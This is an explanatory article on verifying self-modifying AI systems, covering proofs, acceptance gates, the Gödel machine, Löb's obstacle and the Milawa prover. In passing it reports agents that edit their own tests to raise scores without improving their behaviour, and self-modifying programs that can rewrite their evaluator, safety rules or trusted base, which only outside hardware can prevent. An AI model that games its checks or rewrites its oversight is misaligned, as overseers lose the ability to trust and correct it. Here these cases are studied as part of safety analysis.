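# Verifying self-improving AI systems and reporting partial proofs honestly

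## What can be claimed and proved about a self-improvement

A self-modifying system is a program that can change its own code, prompts, tools or weights. Most such systems today are agents, in which a large language model pursues a goal by reading files, running code and calling other tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and an agent may change either the model or the scaffold. The change may not be an improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a classification by Yampolskiy whose lowest level is code that alters itself without necessarily performing better, as some computer viruses do. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the system better by a stated measure, and that measure is part of the claim. *Recursive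 Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats "better" as meaningless without an evaluator.

Theorists took up the problem long before anyone could build such a system. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. In 2026 the problem is practical because agents edit the code and prompts around their own models, and Ren and colleagues see self-improving agents moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. AI laboratories also report that models help develop the next ones. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026.

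### One change and four claims about it

Suppose an agent looks after a company's shared files. It constantly sorts files by size or date, and it sorts its own rules by priority because it applies the first rule that fits each file. The agent then replaces its sorting routine with a faster one it has written. It could now make four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the new routine gives the same outputs as the old one, that the new routine is faster, that the agent as a whole now does its tasks better, or that the agent is still safe.

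A proof can settle whether the outputs are the same if someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives a standard one for sorting. A function f is a sorting algorithm if, for every list l, f(l) is a permutation of l and is in increasing order. Both conditions are needed, because a program that always returned the empty list would satisfy the ordering condition. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a random sample of their machine-translated specifications and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy.

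A list of plain numbers can be sorted in only one way, so any two routines that meet the full specification give identical outputs on it. But records with equal keys, such as two rules with the same priority, can appear in either order in a sorted list, so an old and a new routine can both be correct and still give different outputs. Google met this problem when preparing to replace the standard C++ sorting routine. According to *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022), an engineer's account of the project, a couple of thousand tests depended on an order of equal elements that the routine had never guaranteed, and fixing them took about a year.

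Speed has to be measured. In *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, Beckert, Sanders and colleagues proved a Java sorting routine correct for all inputs, but they measured its speed, and found it 1.3 to 1.8 times faster than the standard library's routine on large inputs. A proof can limit the number of steps, for instance by showing that the number of comparisons never grows faster than n log n for a list of n elements, but the number of steps does not determine the running time. The Google account discusses a change, found with reinforcement learning, that cut the routine for sorting three integers from 18 machine instructions to 17. The author expects benchmarks to show little or no speedup, because the processor was already overlapping the deleted instruction with other work.

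Proving that the agent does its tasks better is harder still, because nobody has a specification for looking after files well. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives each program a true score, which may be impossible to compute because it can depend on everything the program would ever do. Developers therefore use a proxy score, a measurable stand-in such as a benchmark result. A faster sort may not change that score if the agent spends most of its time waiting for the language model. The score can also rise for the wrong reason. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that agents that edit their behaviour and their own tests together can improve their test results without improving the behaviour they deploy.

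Safety can be partly proved, but only for forbidden outcomes that someone has listed, because "still safe" is too vague to prove. Suppose one of an agent's rules forbids it to delete anything in the backup folder, and another rule of equal priority tells it to delete files that nobody has opened for a year. The old sorting routine happened to put the prohibition first. The new one puts it second, so the deletion rule now takes precedence and the agent starts deleting old backups, even though the new routine meets its specification. A proof attempt would have exposed this if someone had written down "the agent never deletes a file in the backup folder" as a property to preserve. Checking each change on its own is also not enough. *Masked Erosion* (2026) cites research in which updates that were individually safe interacted unsafely.

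### From specification to checked proof

In a machine-checked proof, a small, fixed program has checked every step. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026), which describes the verification of parts of Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, gives a short example. The example function finds the remainder when a number x is divided by 3,329, without performing a division. It multiplies x by 1,290,168 and drops the last 32 binary digits to get a quotient, then subtracts 3,329 times that quotient from x. For x = 5,000 the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671.

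The specification has a precondition, which the caller must respect, and a postcondition, which the function must deliver. Here the precondition is that x is less than twice 3,329. The postcondition is that the function finishes without an error and returns the correct remainder. One tool translates the code into Lean, a language for writing mathematics and proofs, and another works through the translation line by line. Three proof obligations remain, that is, statements that must all be proved for the overall claim to follow:

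- the second multiplication does not exceed what a 64-bit number can hold;
- the subtraction does not go below zero;
- the result equals the remainder.

Lean's automation proves all three. If it had proved only two, the claim about the function would not follow. For the same reason, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that write verified software, counts a task as solved only when the agent has proved every specification in it. If one specification is left unproved, the software may contain a bug that the missing proof would have ruled out.

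A loop may run any number of times, so no tool can step through every possible run. The verifier instead states an invariant, a property that must hold before and after every pass. In a sorting loop, it might be that the elements already placed and the elements still waiting together make up the original list. If the invariant holds at the start and each pass preserves it, then it holds at the end, however many passes there were. The same reasoning makes proof attractive for self-modifying systems. If the first version of the file agent never deletes backups, and every accepted change preserves that property, then the thousandth version never deletes them either. Someone still has to prove that the invariant holds, because a stated invariant can be false. Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues, in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, confirmed that a sorting routine in Java's standard library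 was correct but found that an invariant written in its source code did not hold.

Verifying even a sorting routine can take considerable work. For the fast Java routine, Beckert and colleagues specified the main properties of about 900 lines of code in 8 lines, but needed another 2,500 or so lines of annotations to guide the prover. There were 179 proof obligations and about a million proof steps, of which people carried out 4,000 by hand, and the work took roughly four person-months. It also exposed a defect in the original version, which never finished when an array contained the same single value many times.

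A proof can be checked mechanically, however hard it was to find, and the checker does not need to know where it came from. *Metamath Zero* (2019) explains that even if the program that produces a proof is full of bugs, the result is still correct if a separate verifier accepts it. Ho and colleagues rely on this when they let AI agents write most of their proofs without trusting the agents' output. A self-modifying agent could likewise write the proof for its own change, and its overseers could check that proof without trusting the agent.

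### What a proof takes for granted

Anyone relying on a proof about software still has to take some things on trust, because the proof is about a mathematical model of that software. KeY, the tool that Beckert and colleagues used, models Java's integers as ordinary mathematical integers, whereas real Java integers have a largest value and wrap round beyond it. The team therefore had to prove separately that no calculation passes the limit. They also assumed that the computer never runs out of memory, and their specification covers only arrays of up to a little over two billion elements.

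The trusted base is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be correct for the proof to apply to the real program. For SymCrypt, Ho and colleagues list the Rust compiler, the two programs that translate Rust code into Lean, Lean's proof-checking core, and hand-written descriptions of certain processor instructions. They also list the formal specification, which people have to check against the published cryptographic standard. The proofs cover only the code's results. The code is also written so that its running time should not leak secrets, but SymCrypt's developers look for such leaks by other means.

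A "trusted" base is one that a proof relies on, whether or not it is trustworthy. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a machine-checked result about sorting, neither requires nor expects its trusted base to be free of bugs. Its approach shortens the list of places where a bug could undermine the result. The list never becomes empty, and *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) calls it the main threat to the validity of any verification result. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites a related distinction from the logician Randy Pollack. A computer can check whether a proof follows the rules of a formal system, but whether the theorem means what people take it to mean is an informal question that no checker can answer.

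A self-modifying agent with permission to edit its compiler or proof checker can change the trusted base, leaving earlier proofs dependent on components that are no longer in place.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

A proof, a test and a statistical estimate differ most in what they establish about cases that nobody has run. A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, as long as the trusted base is sound. When a test passes, it establishes the result only for the input that the tester ran. Extending that result to other inputs means assuming that similar inputs behave alike, which is often reasonable. Testing amounts to a proof only when testers can run every possible input, as Beckert and colleagues did for a few small methods that take a single 32-bit number.

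Sorting offers good examples of extrapolation gone wrong. De Gouw and de Boer describe how trying to prove the correctness of TimSort, a default sorting routine in Java and Android, uncovered an error that could crash programs. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute where de Gouw did the work, the crash occurs only on a large input sorted in a specific way, and an earlier fix had been wrong. In the Google account, some programmers had given the C++ routine comparison functions that broke its rules, in effect violating a precondition. Tests on short lists passed, but a program that ran normally with 30 elements could crash with 31, because the routine switches to a different method above 30.

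A statistical estimate covers untried inputs only as a group. If a tester draws 1,000 inputs at random and the routine handles all of them correctly, the tester can state with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of inputs drawn the same way, because a routine with a 0.3% failure rate would pass all 1,000 tests only about one time in twenty. The estimate does not identify which inputs fail, and it no longer applies when the inputs come from a different source. For example, the defect in the fast Java routine could make it hang on a column of identical entries in an ordinary database. Random arrays of large numbers would almost never consist of one value repeated, so a tester could draw them for years and still report a tiny failure rate.

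However, an estimate is usually the best available evidence about speed and task performance, and a careful estimate is more useful than a proof of the wrong property.

### Sound and complete gates

An acceptance gate is the procedure for deciding, based on the evidence, whether a system adopts a proposed self-modification. It may be a test suite, a proof checker, another AI model or a person. A gate is sound if it never accepts a change that lacks the required property, and complete if it never rejects a change that has it. Moser and colleagues define these terms for automatic gates where the required property is improvement. If p is the current program, q is the proposed one and J is the true score, the gate is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

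Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound because it never accepts anything wrongly, but *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) points out that it accomplishes nothing. A gate that accepts everything is complete but offers no protection.

Useful gates lie in between. A gate that runs a test suite on new sorting routines is usually neither sound nor complete, because it may pass a routine that fails on lists longer than those tested, and it may reject a correct routine because an old test requires equal elements to be in their former order. A gate that requires a machine-checked proof that each routine meets the sorting specification is sound for that specification, provided its trusted base is correct. It is not complete, because it rejects correct routines for which the agent failed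 to find a proof.

Soundness is always relative to a particular property. The gate that demands a proof would rightly accept the file agent's new routine, because the routine does sort correctly. The backups would still be lost, because the property being proved did not cover them.

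## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected total reward over the rest of its working life, a much broader claim than correct sorting. Schmidhuber (2003) set out the design on paper in *Gödel Machines*, with a theorem about the rewrites the machine accepts. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. The machine's program likewise contains a description of itself, which lets it reason about its own future.

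### The solver and the searcher

Any ordinary computer can become a Gödel machine by loading the right software. The software, p, has two parts that run side by side. The solver carries out the machine's task, such as controlling a robot, and it can be any existing method, even a poor one. The searcher looks for ways to rewrite p and for proofs that a rewrite is worthwhile. Because the searcher is part of p, a rewrite can change the solver, the searcher or both.

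A rewrite is worthwhile if it increases utility. Schmidhuber's standard utility function u is the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment to the end of the machine's lifetime, T:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the full state of the computer's memory, Env is the state of the environment, and r(t) is the reward at time t. E is the probability-weighted average over everything the environment might do. Designers may choose another function, such as one based on the worst case, provided they can define it formally.

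To prove anything about future rewards, the searcher needs a formal description of whatever affects them. The designers supply it as axioms, statements that a proof may use without proving them. There are six groups:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the memory. One axiom might state that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- **Rewards and costs:** what each computing step and each output costs, and which inputs count as reward or punishment.
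- **Environment:** how inputs may depend on earlier outputs.
- **Standard mathematics:** arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of symbols.
- **Initial state:** what the memory held at the start, including p.
- **Utility:** the function u.

According to Schmidhuber, p can contain a complete description of itself without circularity because a program can include instructions for printing its own text.

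The searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and each builds a proof by calling six special instructions. *Get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof, and *apply-rule* derives a new theorem from two earlier ones. *Delete-theorem* frees memory. *State2theorem* reads part of the machine's memory and adds the contents as a theorem with a time stamp. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. *Set-switchprog* stores a candidate program, called switchprog, that would carry out a rewrite. *Check* tests whether the latest theorem is the one that permits the rewrite.

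A proof technique can write to the proof only through these instructions, so every line is an axiom, an observation or a valid consequence of earlier lines. The machine therefore needs no separate checker for finished proofs. Its trusted base consists of these instructions, the axioms and the physical computer. Some parts of memory change while the machine is reading them, so *State2theorem*, the instruction that records observations, first tests whether the part it is about to read will stay unchanged, and does nothing if it will not.

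### The theorem that permits a switch

The machine may run switchprog only after proving what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Both sides of the inequality describe the same machine at time t₁, except for one bit of memory. The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set as follows". If the bit is 1, switchprog takes control, and if it is 0, the present program keeps running, including its searcher. The inequality means that switching at t₁ has higher expected utility than leaving the searcher running.

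The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. When *check* finds a target theorem, it makes sure that t₁ has not passed, sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts switchprog. Switchprog can then overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

Switching is compared with continued searching, which is a more demanding test than comparing it with never changing. Suppose the file agent has a million steps left, needs 100 steps for each task and earns one unit of reward per task. A candidate switchprog would spend 1,000 steps installing a routine that needs only 50 steps per task, and it would delete the searcher to save memory. Switching would earn 999,000 / 50 = 19,980 units, against 10,000 for never changing.

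But suppose the present searcher, if left alone, would find a better rewrite after 100,000 steps. That rewrite also takes 1,000 steps to install, and it cuts each task to 20 steps. Waiting then earns 1,000 units before the rewrite and 899,000 / 20 = 44,950 after it, or 45,950 in total. The target theorem is therefore false for the candidate that deletes the searcher.

Another candidate installs the same 50-step routine but keeps the searcher running at the same speed. By step 100,000 the agent has earned 1,980 units instead of 1,000, and it then makes the better rewrite as before, for a total of 46,930. The target theorem is true for this candidate, and the agent may switch if it can find a proof.

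A proof only has to establish which total is larger, not calculate either one. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that the gain outweighs the brief time needed to install the rewrite, whatever the exact utilities are.

### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any utility function that designers can formalise, if the axioms are consistent. Under these conditions, whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, starting the current switchprog has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one.

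The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of leaving the searcher running, which accounts for every alternative switchprog it might find later and the time needed to find them. If one of those were worth waiting for, the inequality would be false and the machine could not prove it. The machine therefore does not accept a small gain just because it finds that gain first.

The same reasoning covers later rewrites. A rewrite that damaged the machine's ability to judge future changes would lower its future rewards, and the left-hand side would include that loss. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no second system to supervise how it improves itself, and no third to supervise the second.

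"Globally optimal" is a weaker claim than it sounds. The theorem compares switching now only with continuing with the present searcher. It does not show that the new program is the best possible one, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite. The comparison also depends on the axioms and the utility function, and for a real machine the axioms must be true as well as consistent. For example, an axiom that the disk never fills up could be consistent with the other axioms but false. The machine could use it to prove a target theorem and then make itself worse.

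If the axioms are true and the trusted base works, the proof requirement guarantees only that each rewrite the machine adopts has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version, in which the machine may adopt any rewrite it can prove is at least as good as continuing.

### True improvements without a proof

Requiring a proof can exclude useful rewrites. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those statements may concern useful rewrites. A Gödel machine must ignore such rewrites even if it has unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber accepts in a popular account for the website Serious Science that his machine cannot overcome these limits. One can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove a target theorem. Theorists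 proved in 2026 that every proof-checking gate misses some improvements.

Schmidhuber gives two reasons not to worry about the impossibility results. They concern infinite classes of programs, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. He also argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people cannot do much better than the machine.

The second argument is less convincing. Engineers often adopt changes without a proof, as Beckert and colleagues did when they measured the speed of their sorting routine instead of proving it. A Gödel machine can use measurements too, because *state2theorem* turns them into theorems and the probability axioms let it draw conclusions from them. But it can act on a benchmark result only if its axioms specify how past results bear on future performance, whereas engineers usually judge this for themselves.

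### The cost of finding a proof

Even when a proof exists, the machine may not find it in time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof technique w a prior probability P(w), a guess made before the search starts about how likely w is to succeed. In a programming language with K instructions, a program of length l can have probability K⁻ˡ, which favours short programs.

The search runs in phases. In phase i, the searcher runs every program w whose probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. After each program, it undoes that program's changes to temporary memory. Each phase allows twice as much time as the one before, and each program's share is proportional to its probability.

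Suppose a program of 20 instructions, written in a language with 32 instructions, would produce the required proof in 1,024 steps. Its prior probability is 32⁻²⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the searcher gives it that fraction of the time. The searcher first runs it in phase 100, for a single step, and does not run it for all 1,024 steps until phase 110. That phase may take up to 2¹¹⁰ steps, or about 1.3 × 10³³, because every other program also gets its share. At a billion steps per second, the phase could last about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

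Schmidhuber describes this search as near-bias-optimal, meaning that it spends not much more time on any program than the program's prior probability warrants. He also proves that the search time has an optimal growth rate. If a fixed program w needs f(k) steps to produce a proof of difficulty k, the search needs at most a constant multiple of f(k) / P(w). In the example, 1 / P(w) is 2¹⁰⁰, but big-O notation omits this factor because it does not change as k grows. The search can therefore have an optimal growth rate and still be far too slow to be practical.

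Schmidhuber criticises earlier methods for this reason. Marcus Hutter's general problem solvers, the closest forerunners of the Gödel machine, also search through proofs. Schmidhuber puts their hidden constants at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Their proof searchers are fixed, whereas a Gödel machine can in principle replace its own with a faster one. However, the original searcher has to find the proof that permits the first replacement.

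A better prior can greatly shorten the search. If the same 1,024-step program had a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, it would finish in a phase of at most 2⁵⁰ steps, which takes about 13 days at a billion steps per second. Designers could raise the probability of useful programs by adding helpful theorems to the axioms, so that the searcher does not have to prove them. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems those should be. He also describes reusing earlier successes by giving half the search time to programs that begin with the most recently successful one, but this helps only after the first success.

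AI agents can now produce some proofs without anything like this blind enumeration, as Ho and colleagues found with SymCrypt. But those proofs are about fixed functions with precise specifications, whereas a target theorem is about the whole future of a program that includes the prover.

### False axioms and a wrong goal

A proof about future rewards also depends on what the designers assumed about the world. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot must find hidden petrol depots before its tank runs dry. The designers do not know how the environment will respond, so they assume that responses that are hard to compute are unlikely. If that assumption is wrong, the robot may prove that a new search strategy will extend its life and still run out of petrol while following it.

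A false axiom that makes a definite prediction can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose an axiom states that a certain input never occurs, and the machine then observes that input. *State2theorem* adds the observation to the proof, where it contradicts the axiom. In standard logic, any statement can be derived from a contradiction, including a target theorem for a harmful switchprog.

Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic predictions avoid some of these problems, because an unlikely observation does not contradict a statement that it was unlikely. He recommends a similar approach to hardware errors, in which a realistic machine would treat its theorems as true only with a certain probability.

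The utility function can be wrong even when every other axiom is right. Schmidhuber says the machine can swap its utility function for one that promises huge rewards for nothing only if the swap is provably better according to the present function. This protects a bad utility function as much as a good one. If the file agent earns rewards for tidy folders and loses nothing when backups disappear, it may correctly prove that deleting backups increases its utility. It would then have no reason to adopt a function that values them.

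Schmidhuber describes a similar case in which a machine earns the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action as quickly as possible. Such a machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting, but designers could create one by choosing rewards carelessly.

### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, then a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, led the best-documented attempt to build a Gödel machine. He and Schmidhuber published *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* in 2011 and another paper on implementation in 2012. Despite the first paper's title, Steunebrink described the construction of an actual Gödel machine as ongoing work when Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him for *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*.

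Steunebrink had built a programming system called Sleight, in which a running program can inspect and change its own code, its variables and the record of what it is doing. Sleight divides the computer's work into tiny blocks, and a program can stop to examine itself between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, it had about 50 million chances to do so per second. Sleight can also run a solver, a searcher and a scheduler that divides time between them. A program can cripple itself, but he said it could not crash the underlying system.

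Steunebrink thought this solved the technical problem of letting a program examine itself at any moment, but the proofs were still missing. He was working on a formal description of how the system runs, written inside a program running on that system. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would work on code that contained the prover itself and changed during the proof search. He also named Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs, as a possible theoretical obstacle.

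Two months later, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, stated that no implementation existed and doubted that the design was practical. Schmidhuber and Steunebrink were among the 13 authors. The paper raises three main objections:

- Nobody had explained how to design an initial solver and a utility function general enough for non-trivial tasks.
- The searcher needs either very powerful axioms, which demand great foresight from the programmer, or a search that is probably too expensive to carry out.
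- A proof must cover the cumulative effect of all future rewrites, which is extremely hard to establish.

Schmidhuber's original paper replies to part of the first objection. The initial solver does not have to be general or optimal, so designers can run the searcher alongside any suboptimal method they already have for a problem. If the searcher never finds a proof, the machine still has the original solver and loses only the computing time spent on the search. This makes the design usable in principle from the first day, but any advantage over the plain solver depends on finding proofs. The reply does not address the objections about the search, and designers still have to write a suitable utility function.

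Nivel and colleagues built a system that needs no such proofs. It adds and removes small pieces of its own code, gives new pieces little influence at first and keeps those that make good predictions. After watching about 20 hours of interviews between two people, it could take either role in a similar interview, and the team found no errors in its behaviour. This result covers one kind of task, and the system's own developers judged it. They acknowledge that the method could fail in a deceptive environment, and they barred the system from rewriting the part that manages its goals.

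### Where the design stands in 2026

No full implementation of the Gödel machine appears to exist as of October 2026. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates or benchmark scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which borrows the name, relies on benchmarks.

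The same paper, a preprint from July 2026, claims that the Gödel machine is equivalent to a kind of program that Zhang and colleagues propose as a model for self-improving AI. Such a program has access to its own source code, which a classical theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene makes possible. It simulates itself for a limited number of steps, then an evaluator judges the result and a modifier writes the next version. To obtain the equivalence, Zhang and colleagues replace the evaluator with a test for a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and the modifier with his proof searcher. They then argue that both systems start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order and respond identically to the environment between rewrites.

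With those replacements, the result is nearly true by definition, and Zhang and colleagues describe the two acceptance conditions as equal by definition. Their notion of equivalence also leaves out speed. A program that simulates itself step by step normally takes longer than one that runs directly, and Schmidhuber's utility function counts computing time. Two systems that make the same rewrites could therefore receive different rewards.

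The theorem is about abstract programs. Zhang and colleagues say their construction does not show that current language models contain such a mechanism. To use it, a language model would still need true axioms about itself and its surroundings, a suitable utility function and a feasible way to find proofs.

More importantly for overseers, they also find that, in their model, a fully self-modifying program can rewrite any part of its source code, including its evaluator and any safety rule stored there. They apply this to the Gödel machine too, because its axioms are part of the software it can rewrite. A proof requirement inside the program can discourage a harmful change to those axioms, but only something outside the program's reach, such as separate hardware, can rule it out.

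## Trusting a successor's proofs: Löb's theorem and the Milawa proof checker

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher has to rely on proofs it has not yet seen, because the new searcher will approve further rewrites and the machine must judge in advance whether they will be good. Steunebrink suspected that Löb's theorem might be an obstacle. The theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, establishes when a formal theory can prove that its own proofs lead to true conclusions.

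### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that can handle ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to encode proofs as numbers, so T can express the statement "φ has a proof in T". Logicians write this as □φ. Anyone who trusts T would expect it to prove □φ → φ, meaning "if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true", for every statement φ. Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent T. With ⊢ standing for "proves", it reads:

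If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove that a proof of φ would guarantee φ only if T already proves φ itself.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T has no proof of φ, and therefore that adding "not φ" to T cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged theory thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

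For example, let φ be 0 = 1. If T could prove that a proof of 0 = 1 in T implies 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1. Restricting T to short proofs does not remove the difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited memory and time.

### An agent that cannot approve its equal

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied the theorem to agents that build other agents. A tiling agent approves building successors very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

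Suppose the file agent takes an action a only if T proves a → S, where S is the statement that the backups remain intact. It now considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Building is itself an action, so the agent must first prove that it leaves the backups intact. The attempt goes as follows:

1. The successor takes an action a only if T proves a → S.
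2. The agent cannot list the successor's actions in advance. All it can prove about each of them is □(a → S), that a proof of safety exists.
3. To conclude that the backups remain intact, it has to get from □(a → S) to a → S. Since it does not know which action the successor will choose, it needs T to prove □(a → S) → (a → S) for every possible action.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given action only if it already proves a → S for that action.
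5. One possible action is deleting the backups. T would therefore have to prove that deleting the backups leaves them intact.

If T is reliable, the agent cannot approve the successor by this route, even if the successor is safe. The reference page *Tiling Agents* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appeared, calls this failure the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle arises because the agent has to approve all the successor's actions at once. If it could work out each action beforehand, it could prove each one safe separately, but then it would have little reason to build the successor. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares use the title term for an agent's reasoning about smarter successors whose actions it cannot predict in detail. The agent could also keep its own proof checker and make the successor submit every proof. The obstacle disappears once the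 agent has an actual proof of a → S, but it would then have to check every action the successor took.

Fallenstein and Soares also studied agents that, like the Gödel machine, rewrite themselves based on proofs. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), they found that simple designs fail in one of two ways. Some cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites. Others can put off an important task forever, because at every moment they can prove that a later version will do it. Fallenstein and Soares argue that these problems apply beyond their model.

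How much this hampers a Gödel machine depends on the rewrite. If a rewrite only speeds up the solver, the same searcher keeps running whether or not the machine adopts it, so the machine may be able to prove the gain without proving the searcher reliable. Replacing the searcher is harder to justify because the machine must compare the rewrites that each searcher would approve, and it can prove only that those rewrites would come with a proof. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, but it may never apply to some of the most valuable rewrites.

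### What it costs to get round the obstacle

The simplest response is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. For every statement φ, T₁ adds to T₀ the axiom that if T₀ proves φ, then φ is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, because the axioms of T₁₀ let it trust proofs in T₉. The tenth successor reasons in T₀ and cannot approve a successor of its own. Designers could start from T₁₀₀₀ instead, but the theory would still drop one level per generation, and each version would be able to prove less than the one before.

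Parametric polymorphism replaces the fixed level with an unspecified number κ, so that every generation can use the same theory. Under an extra axiom scheme, if κ is greater than zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, the same statement is true of κ − 1. With a safety goal, for example, an agent acts only if it can prove that the backups will survive the next κ steps. It can conclude that a successor with the same rule will keep the backups safe for κ − 1 steps. The agent's own step brings the total to κ, so it may build the successor.

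Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the agent never infers a statement about κ from a proof of that same statement. The theorems hold for every whole number κ, so the guarantee has no fixed end. However, the method suits only goals that can be checked step by step. "Finish the report eventually" is not such a goal, because however many steps pass without a report, the agent could still finish it later.

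In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a real theorem prover whose higher-order logic can express general statements about sets and functions as well as individual objects. They had to assume a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. This assumption let them build a model of the logic inside the logic itself and ensure that φ means the same in both. They used an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions to extend the method to systems that replace themselves. The stronger theory can justify the weaker one, but anyone who relies on the result has to accept the large cardinals without proof.

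Another response is to give up proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent can be 99.9% confident in its successor without proving the successor right. Armstrong did not show that these agents would approve similar successors. Demski and colleagues sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. In this theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. However, small risks accumulate. If each approval has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 generations is about 63%.

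### How Milawa replaces its own checker

Milawa is a working theorem prover that starts with a simple proof checker and replaces it ten times, each time after checking a proof about the replacement. Jared Davis built it for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin and describes the design in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009). He modelled it on ACL2, an established prover whose reasoning code is large and complicated. He lists 17 ACL2 releases between 1998 and 2009 that fixed reasoning errors. Davis compares simply having such a program verify itself to asking someone whether they ever lie, and the result would not be very convincing.

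He therefore began with a checker, Level 1, that accepts only the most primitive steps of logic. It is about 800 lines of code, short enough for people to read and judge. But its proofs are extremely long. Regrouping "(A or B) or C" as "A or (B or C)", for instance, takes eight steps. Each later level accepts some longer piece of reasoning as a single step. Level 2 adds 26 rules about "and", "or" and "not". Level 10 can use earlier theorems to simplify a formula in one step, and Level 11 can apply a whole sequence of the prover's techniques in one step.

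To install a new checker, the user gives a command called *switch*. Milawa obeys only if the user has already proved, to the satisfaction of the current checker, what Davis calls the new checker's fidelity. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the claim is:

for all x: New(x) → there is a p such that Level1(p) and conclusion(p) = conclusion(x)

Here x is anything the new checker accepts as a proof, and p is a Level 1 proof of the same statement. The new checker is always compared with Level 1, no matter how many switches came before.

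One of the new rules in Level 2 turns "A or B" into "B or A". To justify it, Davis showed how to get the same result with Level 1 steps. A Level 1 proof can include "not A, or A" at any point. Level 1's cut rule combines "A or B" with "not A, or C" to give "B or C", so when C is A, it gives "B or A". Davis wrote a function that carries out this conversion and proved that its output is always a valid Level 1 proof. With a similar function for every new rule, he could prove that any Level 2 proof has a Level 1 equivalent.

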